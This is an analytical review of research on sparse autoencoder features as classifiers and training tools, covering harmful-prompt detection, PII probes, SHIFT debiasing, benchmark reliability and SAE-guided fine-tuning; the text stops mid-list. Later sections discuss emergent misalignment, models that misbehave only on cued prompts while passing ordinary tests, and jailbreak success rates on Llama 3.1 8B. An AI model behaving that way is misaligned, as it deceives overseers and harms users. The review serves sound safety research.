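In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They tested the classifiers on several other synthetic sets and one set written by people. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

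Using each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt allowed the SAE classifiers to beat raw activations on every synthetic set. On the human-written prompts, however, using only the last token worked better. In a test on Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations slightly outperformed SAE features on these prompts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that taking the maximum may overfit to synthetic data, because it gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt.

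Their strongest evidence of transfer comes from a set of synthetic prompts that they translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 for raw activations, and the gap was smaller on the original English versions. The SAE was trained on a data mix weighted heavily towards biology, which may have helped. This result is better than the English living-room feature would suggest, since that feature did not activate on French.

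### A fairer way to pool raw activations

Kantamneni and colleagues objected to the baseline, for which Bricken and colleagues had pooled the raw activations in the same way as the SAE features, taking each coordinate's maximum over all the tokens. The maximum of an SAE feature shows whether a concept appeared anywhere in the prompt. But a single coordinate of the residual stream has no particular meaning, so its maximum is not very informative, and Kantamneni and colleagues report that this pooling works poorly on raw activations.

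They built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to read. It has two weight vectors, q and v, and gives a prompt the score

Σ αₜ (v · xₜ), where αₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σ exp(q · xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation vector of token t, and both sums run over all the tokens. The vector v measures evidence for the label, and q sets each token's weight. Suppose a prompt has three tokens with evidence values of −1, 4 and −1 and q · x values of 0, 3 and 0. The middle token gets 91% of the weight, and the score is about 3.5. A plain average would give 0.67, and the last token alone would give −1.

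The table adds the pooled probes to the earlier comparison on 46 tasks. The scores are AUROC, and the averages are own arithmetic.

| Question | Dense, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, maximum | Dense, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this post hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Is this place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Is this tweet happy? | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
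| Is this physics answer correct? | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Average of 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

Pooling helps most when the evidence is spread through the text, as in an angry or happy post. It hurts on the physics question, where the model has to read to the end to judge the answer. Against a dense probe on the last token, pooling raised the number of tasks the SAE probes won from 1 of 46 (2.2%) to 9 (19.6%). When Kantamneni and colleagues added the attention probe to the baselines, and allowed either pooling or the last token for both the SAE probes and the baselines, the number fell to 4 (8.7%).

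Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from reading more tokens. But this experiment tested the probes on familiar data, so it doesn't explain the gap between 0.96 and 0.90 on translated and encoded prompts. Running an attention probe on such prompts would show whether reading more tokens explains that gap too.

### Toxicity in five languages

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested classifiers for jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic posts on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

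They pooled each feature by summing its strength over all the tokens, then binarised the totals, replacing any total above 1 with 1 and everything else with 0. If a feature has strengths of 0.7, 0 and 0.6 on three tokens, its total of 1.3 becomes 1. A total of 40 also becomes 1, while a total of 0.8 becomes 0. The result is a checklist of the features that appeared in the text, and a logistic regression used the whole list instead of a selected few features.

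Their measure was macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall, the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. Macro F1 averages this score over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The SAE classifiers scored above 0.8 and usually did better than the two baselines, word counts and a dense probe.

That dense probe used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used every token. The word counts cover the whole text but don't use the model's activations. Neither baseline separates the benefit of the SAE from the benefit of using the model's activations from more tokens. A dense probe with attention over the tokens would have been a much stronger baseline, and the hate-speech row above suggests how much difference it could make.

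Kantamneni and colleagues also binarised at the same threshold of 1, which made their SAE probes worse. This isn't a full replication, though, because they binarised the maximum of 128 selected features, not the sum of all of them.

Gallifant and colleagues tested transfer between languages on toxic and harmless texts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and Chinese. A classifier trained on English texts had an F1 score 15–20% lower in other languages than one trained on the language itself. Translating the foreign texts into English first didn't close the gap. The gap stayed about the same as the researchers reduced the training data, so it seems to come more from the change of language than from a shortage of examples.

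It's harder to say which features transferred best. The full binarised set reached the highest scores in the transfer comparison, but its results varied most, and on average it did worse than a small set chosen by Kantamneni and colleagues' ranking, which uses differences between class averages. Gallifant and colleagues still prefer the full set for its "superior peak performance". That peak is the best result over many combinations of languages, layers and models, so using it raises the same problem as picking the best answerability feature. A team with no labels in the new language can't know which combination will be best, so the average matters more.

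The study also used SAE features to predict whether the 9-billion-parameter chat model would answer a factual question correctly. A reader of the jailbreak study had suggested predicting model behaviour as a better use of these features. SAE features again generally beat the last-token dense probe, but features from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted the larger model's success about as well as the larger model's own features. The classifiers may therefore have learned to recognise hard questions, which would require no information specific to the larger model.

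### Personal data in real messages

According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages to its AI agents so that this information wouldn't reach outside model providers. Goodfire and Rakuten couldn't train a detector on real messages for privacy reasons, so they trained it on examples written by a language model and tested it on real messages in English and Japanese.

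The technical account is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which has authors from both companies. In their design, Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the main model and reads each message in pieces of up to 128 tokens. An SAE at layer 12 turns each token's activation into 32,768 features. A classifier then labels the token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none of them. They compared these methods:

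| Method | What it reads | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SAE probe | SAE features of each token | Random forest |
| Activation probe | Raw activation of each token | XGBoost, with a random forest also reported |
| Attention probes | Raw activations or SAE features of many tokens | Learned attention, then a linear classifier |
| DeBERTa | The text itself | A small language model fine-tuned for this task |

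A random forest, like XGBoost, combines many decision trees. The main measure was recall, because a missed address is worse for Rakuten than a false alarm.

On the real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than the activation probes and both attention probes, and its performance fell less in the move from synthetic data. This surprised the researchers, and is the opposite of what Smith and colleagues found for harmful requests. However, the fine-tuned DeBERTa, which is much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, equalled the SAE probe when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of the name or address, and beat it when covering half of the tokens was enough. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that further probes take little extra compute once the Llama model is running.

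Goodfire's most striking results aren't specific to SAEs. The SAE probe had an F1 of 96%, against 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find personal data. It also cost 10 to 500 times less than prompting larger models that did about as well (15 to 500 times, according to the customer page). The first comparison mainly shows that a trained probe can get more out of a small model than a prompt can. As Goodfire notes, the cost saving applies equally to a probe on raw activations.

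### What might explain the difference

The choice of classifier may have favoured the SAE. A decision tree splits on one number at a time, so if the SAE has a feature for phone numbers, a single split can separate most phone numbers from everything else. A tree needs many splits to approximate a direction spread over thousands of raw coordinates, while logistic regression can use the whole direction at once. Bricken and colleagues saw this pattern in their biology test, where decision trees did better on SAE features than on raw activations, but worse than logistic regression on both.

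Goodfire tried logistic regression but chose XGBoost for the raw activations because it performed best. Goodfire doesn't report how logistic regression did on the real messages. If it based the choice on synthetic data, a flexible classifier such as XGBoost could have scored best by fitting quirks of that data, which would hurt it on real messages.

The attention probes are a fairer test, and the one trained on raw activations still did worse than the SAE probe after extensive tuning. But an attention probe on the SAE features also did worse than the random forest on those features, so good transfer depended on the kind of classifier as well as the features.

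Goodfire suggests other reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. The move from synthetic to real messages may be a larger shift than others have tested. Labelling single tokens is a different task from judging a whole prompt. Llama 3.1 8B also doesn't officially support Japanese, and language mattered. On data similar to the training set, SAE probes beat activation probes in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not in English alone. However, the Japanese test used a different SAE and the chat version of the model.

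Another suggestion is that Goodfire's smaller dictionary, with eight features for every number in the activation vector, split concepts less finely. This is plausible for unfamiliar data, because Kantamneni and colleagues used a much larger dictionary in their covariate-shift tests. It is a weaker explanation for wrong labels, where Goodfire's SAE probes also did better in most cases, because Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage in their label-noise test with a dictionary of fewer than five features per number (own arithmetic). Goodfire used random forests for almost all its label-noise comparisons, so the handicap for raw activations could account for some of that difference.

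Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and Goodfire calls this the first known business use of SAEs as a safeguard for a language model. Goodfire supplied the probes and is the source of this account, and nobody outside the two companies can rerun the test on the real messages. However, the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. Deng also co-wrote the Rakuten study. In a February 2026 update to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire announced that it had retired its public SAE demo and programming interface, but did not mention whether Rakuten still uses the probes.

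## Removing misleading features by judgement

Researchers built nearly all the probes so far without using the features' descriptions. A person or another language model can instead read the descriptions and remove the features unrelated to the task. In the best-known experiment of this kind, this made a badly biased classifier about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. But deleting "he", "she" and similar words from the training text can work about as well.

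### The case for reading the features

The usual remedy for a spurious correlation is better data. If every nurse in a training set is a woman, a classifier may learn to identify nurses by gender, and adding some male nurses would correct this. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that such examples are sometimes unavailable. All the examples of one class may come from one source and all those of the other from another, so that the source predicts the label perfectly. The same could happen when people rate a language model's answers. If the raters can only judge easy questions, rewarding correct answers and rewarding answers that please the rater may give the same results every time, so the data can't distinguish the two.

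Someone who can read the features can remove a misleading one without those examples, just by recognising that a classifier for nurses should not use a feature for female names. Marks later argued that most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, where no available data isolates the unwanted behaviour. He attributed only about 35% of the value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated.

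Another commenter doubted that the situation would come up often, since a developer willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could create the missing data instead. How easy that is probably depends on the cue. Examples of male nurses are easy to find, but wrong answers that raters approve of are much harder to collect, because somebody has to know that they are wrong.

### Nurses and professors

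Marks and Rager's team tested their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled with each person's job and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the job perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and used activations averaged over the whole biography.

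SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Read each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features while the model runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data, with those features still ablated.

For the first step, the importance of a feature is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature goes to zero. Running the model again for each feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate the change from the gradient:

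change in loss ≈ −f × (∂loss/∂f)

If the feature's strength f is 2 and the gradient is −0.3, ablating the feature would raise the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier relies on it. The experiments used a more accurate version of this estimate that takes the gradient at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero.

This step found 67 features, spread over several parts of the model. The researchers looked at the ordinary web and book text that activated each feature most, and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated the feature. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

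These are the accuracies on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender instead of their job, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
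| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, who fit the training pattern, but only about 24% of female professors and male nurses, who don't. Ablation changed these figures to about 92% and 84%, and retraining to 95% and 91% (all calculated here from the first two columns). Retraining on biased data didn't bring the bias back, presumably because the classifier no longer had the gender features to learn from.

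Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with a concept bottleneck, a classifier whose only inputs are how closely a text matches each concept on a list. Like SHIFT, it doesn't need balanced labels, and it reached 83.3% accuracy. They couldn't run SHIFT on neurons because hardly any were interpretable, so they used the balanced labels, an unfair advantage, to choose the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating these gave only 75.5%. Ablating 55 SAE features chosen with the same labels gave 88.5%, the same as choosing features by human judgement, but accuracy for the worst-off group was lower (62.9% against 76.0%).

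SHIFT is supposed to work even when nobody knows the misleading cue beforehand, but the people who chose which features to remove had built the gender bias into the data themselves, so they already knew what to look for. A stricter test would be to give the 67 features to someone who knew only that the task was to tell nurses from professors.

A reader judging the features can also remove only information that the SAE has captured. In these SAEs, the reconstruction error made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and any gender information in that error has no description to judge. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) analysed a classifier for the same task using SAEs that were given extra training for it, and still had to track error terms alongside the features.

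### Deleting the words instead

Gender is unusually easy to remove from a biography because a few words convey so much of it. The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* tests how far this explains the result. Ten of the 55 ablated features came from the SAE on the model's embedding layer. That layer processes each token separately, so a feature there can represent a word but not its context, and ablating it is close to deleting a fixed list of words from the text.

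| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablate only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Removing the ten word-level features produced most of the improvement, and worked better than removing the other 45 together. The last two rows show the post's results for a new probe trained on the biased biographies after pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" were removed. At layer 1, this worked as well as SHIFT with retraining.

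The comparison depends on the layer. At layer 4, which the original experiment used, SHIFT with retraining reached 93.1% and word deletion only 86.5%. Someone who had only the biased biographies couldn't have measured which layer was better. Still, the task hardly needs a language model. On a different model, a probe that used only the averaged word embeddings reached 92.7% after word deletion, compared with 89% for one trained on balanced data.

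Word deletion also weakens a claim Marks makes for SHIFT. He wrote that, as far as he knew, concept bottlenecks were the only other technique that could remove a known cue without labelled data isolating it. But deleting pronouns doesn't require gender labels either, only knowing that gender is the problem and which words express it. Marks says the result makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder cases, but that the conceptual argument still holds.

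That seems right, since many cues can't be removed by deleting a list of words. No such list, for example, covers what makes an answer flattering instead of correct. The post proposes testing SHIFT on the models that score answers during training, to see whether removing irrelevant features makes the resulting chatbot less sycophantic. It also suggests using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception. According to the post, no known study had tried to separate concepts of this kind. The post criticises the choice of dataset, not SHIFT itself.

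### A benchmark without the reader

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs, turned SHIFT into an automatic test called spurious correlation removal. It uses Bias in Bios and a set of Amazon reviews. The test trains a biased classifier, ablates the n features most associated with the misleading cue, and calculates

score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where each A is an accuracy on the intended task. A score of 0 means that ablation didn't help, and 1 means that it made the classifier as good as one trained on the right concept. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining (own arithmetic).

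The automatic version replaces the judgement with a second probe, which it trains to predict the cue itself, such as gender. It then picks the features that contribute most to that probe. An earlier version, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), had a language model check which of the selected features were interpretable. Most passed, and scores with and without the check had a correlation of 0.81, so the check made little difference. *SAEBench* dropped the language-model judge to avoid its cost and possible biases.

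This makes sense for comparing SAEs, but the test no longer covers the situation SHIFT was meant for. Training a probe for gender requires gender labels, and anyone who has them for a varied set of biographies could build a balanced training set, or erase the gender direction from the activations with an existing method such as LEACE. A high score shows that an SAE keeps gender in features that can be removed without much damage, but not that a reader could have found those features unaided.

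The score may not show even that much. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested it on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, for which he could construct a perfect SAE. With the usual setting of ten ablated features, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 SAEs he trained. Among the trained SAEs, the score tracked true quality fairly well at that setting, with a correlation of 0.65. But the correlation fell to −0.15 with 100 ablated features and −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

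One likely reason is that a perfect SAE represents a cue with very few features, so a test that removes 500 must also remove hundreds of others, including some that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the cue over many features loses less of the information the classifier needs.

On a real model, Gemma-2-2B, Chanin found that the score with 500 ablated features fell as training went on. With only ten ablated, it still fell for two of four SAEs. In the 2024 study, scores rose on average during training, but that study covered only about 200 million tokens, and scores had reached 85% of their final value after the first 20 million. Chanin's main runs lasted 1.5 billion tokens and used a different layer.

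The scores are also noisy. Chanin tested the same SAE five times with ten ablated features and got an average score of 0.174. He calculated that the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.03 for the difference to be detectable with a single run of each. He recommends that researchers stop using the test. His criticism doesn't affect the accuracies in the original SHIFT experiment, but a claim that a new SAE design is better at removing spurious correlations needs more evidence than this score.

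### When the right feature is too narrow

Kantamneni and colleagues tried removing features on three of their covariate-shift tasks where sparse probes had done badly. For each task, they took the eight features that differed most between the classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each feature, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. They then compared a probe that used all eight features with probes that used only the highest-ranked ones.

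Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for the question-answering task. The preprint reports an increase of 0.077 for the politician task, but cites it as evidence that the task needs all eight features. This conclusion would make sense only if the AUROC had fallen.

Even the two clear gains are small compared with the losses they were meant to repair. o1 also had some help, because it was told to rank a feature lower if it would mislead the probe under that particular shift. Someone preparing a classifier for unknown data couldn't give that instruction.

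SHIFT had worked much better because its classifier failed for a different reason. In Bias in Bios, the nursing features were reliable but the gender features outweighed them, so removing the gender features was enough. In the living-room task, o1 correctly ranked the living-room feature first, but removing the other seven features can't make that one activate on the French phrase.

Judgement also depends on accurate feature descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified examples related to Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reader who trusted that description would have removed the best feature for the task. In other cases, a reader would be right to suspect the feature. The best single feature for recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, with an AUROC of 0.782, apparently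 responds to strings of numbers and mathematical notation.

### Finding faults in the data

An odd feature can point to a problem in the dataset itself. Kantamneni and colleagues found such a problem in a dataset for telling human texts from ChatGPT's. A single feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, yet it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They looked at the texts and found that ChatGPT's were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A classifier could score well by learning this difference, but it would then fail on texts trimmed differently.

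The researchers found a second fault in CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, but it was often active on sentences labelled as grammatical, many of which did look ungrammatical. They had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's for 25% of them. When CoLA's creators ran a similar check with native speakers, the disagreement was 13%, so part of the 25% may come from the models judging grammar differently from native speakers.

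Ordinary probes found both faults too. The weights of a dense probe form a direction, just as an SAE feature does, so researchers can run the probe over a lot of ordinary text and look at the tokens that score highest. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with 2.8 million tokens, and the probe for ChatGPT's writing was most active on punctuation. On CoLA, most of the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that logistic regression classified as ungrammatical really were ungrammatical. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers had believed that only SAE probes could find such cues. At Nanda's suggestion, they tried the dense probe as a sanity check and were surprised that it worked.

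SAEs keep two advantages over dense probes here. Public websites already describe many SAE features, which saves the work of running a probe over millions of tokens. An SAE can also list several cues separately, while a dense probe gives only one direction, which may blend them. If ChatGPT's texts differed from the human ones in punctuation, length and spelling, a reader looking at the dense probe's top tokens might notice only the strongest difference.

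Marks thinks that reading a dense probe in this way is arguably also interpretability, so the result weakens the case for SAEs but not for interpretability in general. He was more troubled by an exercise in which teams investigated a model with a hidden flaw, because plain semantic search was a good alternative to SAEs there.

The gain in robustness depends little on which tool finds the fault in the data. Removing the stray full stops or correcting the labels helps every classifier trained on the data afterwards, including a dense probe, as in the harmful-request study by Smith and colleagues.

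### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after it has learned the wrong rule. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted directions during training, so that the model learns something else in the first place. To remove a direction v of unit length from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

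h′ = h − (v · h)v

For example, if v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 2), then h′ = (0, 2). The later layers receive nothing along v, whatever the earlier layers put there, so fine-tuning can't reduce the loss by increasing h's component along v. It has to fit the training examples in some other way.

This method does not require an SAE. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, also produces candidates that a person can try to interpret, so it is the natural baseline. Ablating randomly chosen directions would show how much of any effect comes from disturbing the training. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes Casademunt and colleagues' work as one of the promising follow-ups to SHIFT, though still in fairly artificial settings.

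Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations, is an obvious target for such methods. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI linked it to SAE features for personas, meaning characters that the model can take on. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how the researchers began their search by comparing the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and picking out the features whose activity had changed most. This gives a shortlist of features for a person to review, much as the first step of SHIFT does.

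Changing the training prompts is a much easier way to change what a model learns from such data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaves it out when the model is in use. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general. This reduced emergent misalignment in several settings, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the training data. A second 2025 paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* cites Casademunt and colleagues' method as earlier work with the same purpose, and argues that changing the prompt is simpler. Any gain from ablating SAE features during fine-tuning should be compared with the gain from adding this instruction.

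Inoculation prompting has a weakness that feature ablation might share. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies, including inoculation prompting, can leave bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. Adding written-out reasoning to the training examples reduced the problem without eliminating it. The study left out methods that act on the model's activations during training, because companies don't commonly use them. A model trained with a direction ablated could also pass ordinary tests and still misbehave on prompts that resemble its fine-tuning data, so tests of the method should include such prompts.

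## Fine-tuning guided by sparse features

Ablating a concept during fine-tuning limits what a model can learn. SAE features can also help select the examples a model trains on, or provide a target for its activations. Suresh and colleagues tried both in a study published at ICML 2026. In their most striking result, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss of general ability. But they never trained the same model without an SAE target, so we can't tell how much the SAE contributed. In a better-controlled study, holding back 20 chosen SAE features during fine-tuning prevented most emergent misalignment, while holding back 20 random ones had no effect.

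### Typos and extra features

The data-selection method is based on the observation that unfamiliar text activates more SAE features. Suresh and colleagues trained an SAE on each of the eight layers of their story-trained model, a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 whose training data contained no typos. They added typos to new stories by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changing capitals, with at most one change per word. The number of different features active over the whole story rose almost linearly with the share of altered words. With a typo in every word, the layer 6 SAE had nearly 30% more active features than on clean text.

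They call the extra features spurious, meaning that the model infers concepts that aren't in the text. But some of these features may be accurate. For example, a feature that responds to unusual capitals should activate on a story with random capitals.

The small model reads text one character at a time, so a typo doesn't change the number of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, a misspelled word can split into more tokens than the correct word, so more features can be active. The number of active features increased in Llama too, by up to 10% on MMLU-CF, a version of the MMLU exam designed to exclude questions that models have seen in training.

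Accuracy fell as the features increased, but the typos could have caused both changes, so the extra features may not have caused the errors. Accuracy also fell less on MMLU-CF. Llama lost about 16 points on the original exam with typos in 5% of the words, but only 7 points on MMLU-CF with typos in 75% of them. Part of the loss on the original exam may therefore come from typos disrupting the model's recall of memorised questions.

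### The energy score

To measure how unfamiliar a text is, Suresh and colleagues combine the SAE's reconstruction error with its active features in what they call the energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active on that data. The table shows how much a feature of strength 2 adds to the score when the logarithms are natural.

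| How often the feature is active | log((1 − p) / p) | Contribution at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (p = 0.01) | 4.60 | 9.19 |
| 50% (p = 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| 90% (p = 0.9) | −2.20 | −4.39 |

A token with the median error and only the rare feature active would score 1 + 9.19 = 10.19. If the other two features were also active, the score would fall to 5.80, so a text can activate more features and still count as more familiar.

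The logarithm makes sense if each feature is either on or off, independently of the others. The sum over the active features then measures how much less likely this set of features is than no active features at all. A feature that is active 90% of the time contributes a negative amount because it is more likely to be on than off.

Multiplying by strength makes this harder to justify. If the common feature had a strength of 20, it would lower the score by 44 and cancel almost five rare features of strength 2 (own arithmetic), even if such a high strength was very unusual.

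The two parts of the score also seem to differ greatly in size. Suresh and colleagues say that the scaling makes them similar, but under this formula a token with the median error adds only 1 to the score. Clean stories averaged 527.9 at layer 6, so nearly all of that came from the features, unless the calculation scaled the error differently.

The score distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar text. It averaged 568.7 on the same stories with typos in half the words, 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare. SAEs trained from three other random starts gave nearly identical results for typos, even though such SAEs learn different individual features. The score doesn't depend on any of these features having a clear meaning.

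Suresh and colleagues compared the energy score with two older measures of unfamiliarity, entropy and Mahalanobis distance. Entropy is high when a model spreads its predictions over many tokens. Mahalanobis distance is how far an activation is from the average training activation, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It is the more useful baseline because it uses the same layer as the energy score but doesn't need an SAE.

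| AUROC for detecting typos | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in 20% of words | 0.815 | 0.762 | 0.573 |
| Typos in 80% of words | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.784 |

The energy score did better than Mahalanobis distance at both typo rates, and its lead was moderate at the lower rate. This is one of the few fair comparisons in which an SAE method beats a simple alternative, although a spellchecker would probably detect these typos too.

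### Choosing training examples

A model trained without typos might learn more from the texts least familiar to it. To test this, Suresh and colleagues sorted stories damaged with typos by energy score, split them into ten equal groups, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the small GPT-2 on each. They excluded the typos from the loss so that the model would learn to read typos without learning to make them. They then tested each copy on damaged stories from the full range of energy scores.

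With scores from layer 6, training on stories above the 70th percentile gave a final loss more than 3% lower than training on the lowest-scoring tenth. Training on the top tenth also needed only two-thirds as many steps as training on the lowest tenth to reach the same loss. At some middle layers, however, stories with medium scores were the most useful, so a developer would need validation data to decide which scores to prefer.

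The lowest tenth is a weak baseline, because nobody would choose the most familiar stories. Random selection is the natural alternative, but Suresh and colleagues don't report a run that used it. Their results for the ten groups allow a rough estimate. As a percentage of the loss for the lowest tenth, the average loss over all ten groups is 97.8%, the best group's loss is 96.8%, and the top tenth's is 97.1%. A random sample would contain stories from every group, so its loss would probably be close to the average. Choosing by energy would then improve on random choice by about 1% or less (own arithmetic).

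The comparison with other ways of choosing stories has a similar problem. Suresh and colleagues say that the energy score led to a lower final loss in every group than entropy or Mahalanobis distance did. But their figures give each loss as a percentage of the loss for the lowest tenth by the same measure:

| Training stories | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
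| Seventh tenth | 96.8% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Top tenth | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.9% |

These percentages show how much each measure matters for training, but we would need the actual losses to tell which measure selected the best stories. For example, suppose training on the lowest tenth gave a loss of 1.02 for the energy score and 1.00 for Mahalanobis distance. The losses for the seventh tenth would then be 0.988 and 0.981, so Mahalanobis distance would have selected better training data despite its higher percentage.

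The benefit almost disappeared when Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment on a full-sized model, Llama 3.1 8B, using LoRA and five groups of stories. They describe the gains as "fairly minimal" and suggest that Llama's original training data already included many typos. This limits the method's practical value, because most developers start from a model like Llama that has already been trained on a large part of the internet.

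Others have used SAE features to choose instruction data, the examples that teach a model to follow requests. *H-MSAE* (2026) organises features from coarse to fine and picks examples that cover many of them. It also notes that elaborate selection methods don't always beat random selection on larger datasets, which is another reason to compare the energy score with a random baseline.

### Writing examples for missing features

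A developer can use an SAE to find what a training set is missing, instead of choosing among existing examples. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a small training set with a larger collection of text from the target domain. A language model first picks out the SAE features relevant to the task. If the larger collection activates 200 of these features and the training set activates 150 of those 200, coverage is 0.75 and 50 features are missing.

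For each missing feature, a language model writes candidate examples based on the feature's description. The method uses the SAE to pick one candidate that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. The language model then writes more examples from a prompt containing this pair. The method keeps those that activate the feature strongly enough.

A model trained on 2,000 examples made this way did about as well on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, as one trained on 300,000 examples from an earlier method, MAGPIE. Li and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between coverage and performance. They report that SAE features worked better for this purpose than clusters of ordinary text embeddings, a comparison that matters because it tests whether the method needs an SAE.

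This does not yet amount to robustness to unfamiliar data. The method needs text from the target domain to identify missing features, so it can prepare a model only for a change that the developer already expects. It also counts a feature as covered after a single example, which may teach the model very little.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a similar method for safety training. With the same budget, examples written for particular features covered 99.74% of the target features, more than either examples sampled from existing safety data or safety examples written without such targets. Because the method is designed to increase coverage, this result mainly confirms that it works as intended. A separate test is needed to show whether the extra coverage helps a model refuse new kinds of attack.

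### Moving jailbreaks towards refusal

Suresh and colleagues also used SAE features as a target for fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection whose tricks are mostly role-play or invented justifications. Another language model graded the replies and counted 46% of the attacks as successful.

On the last token of the prompt at layer 19, successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 features most correlated with success, while unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. Suresh and colleagues argue that the concepts these features represent distract the model from the harmful request. But they chose the features because of their link with success, so some difference was inevitable. A simpler possibility is that the features represent fiction or mild requests, which the model is more willing to answer.

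The number of extra features also predicts only modestly whether an attack succeeds. A classifier using only this number was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing that the attack would fail.

The fine-tuning itself has three steps:

1. Record the SAE features on the last token of each unsuccessful jailbreak, and average them to get a target c.
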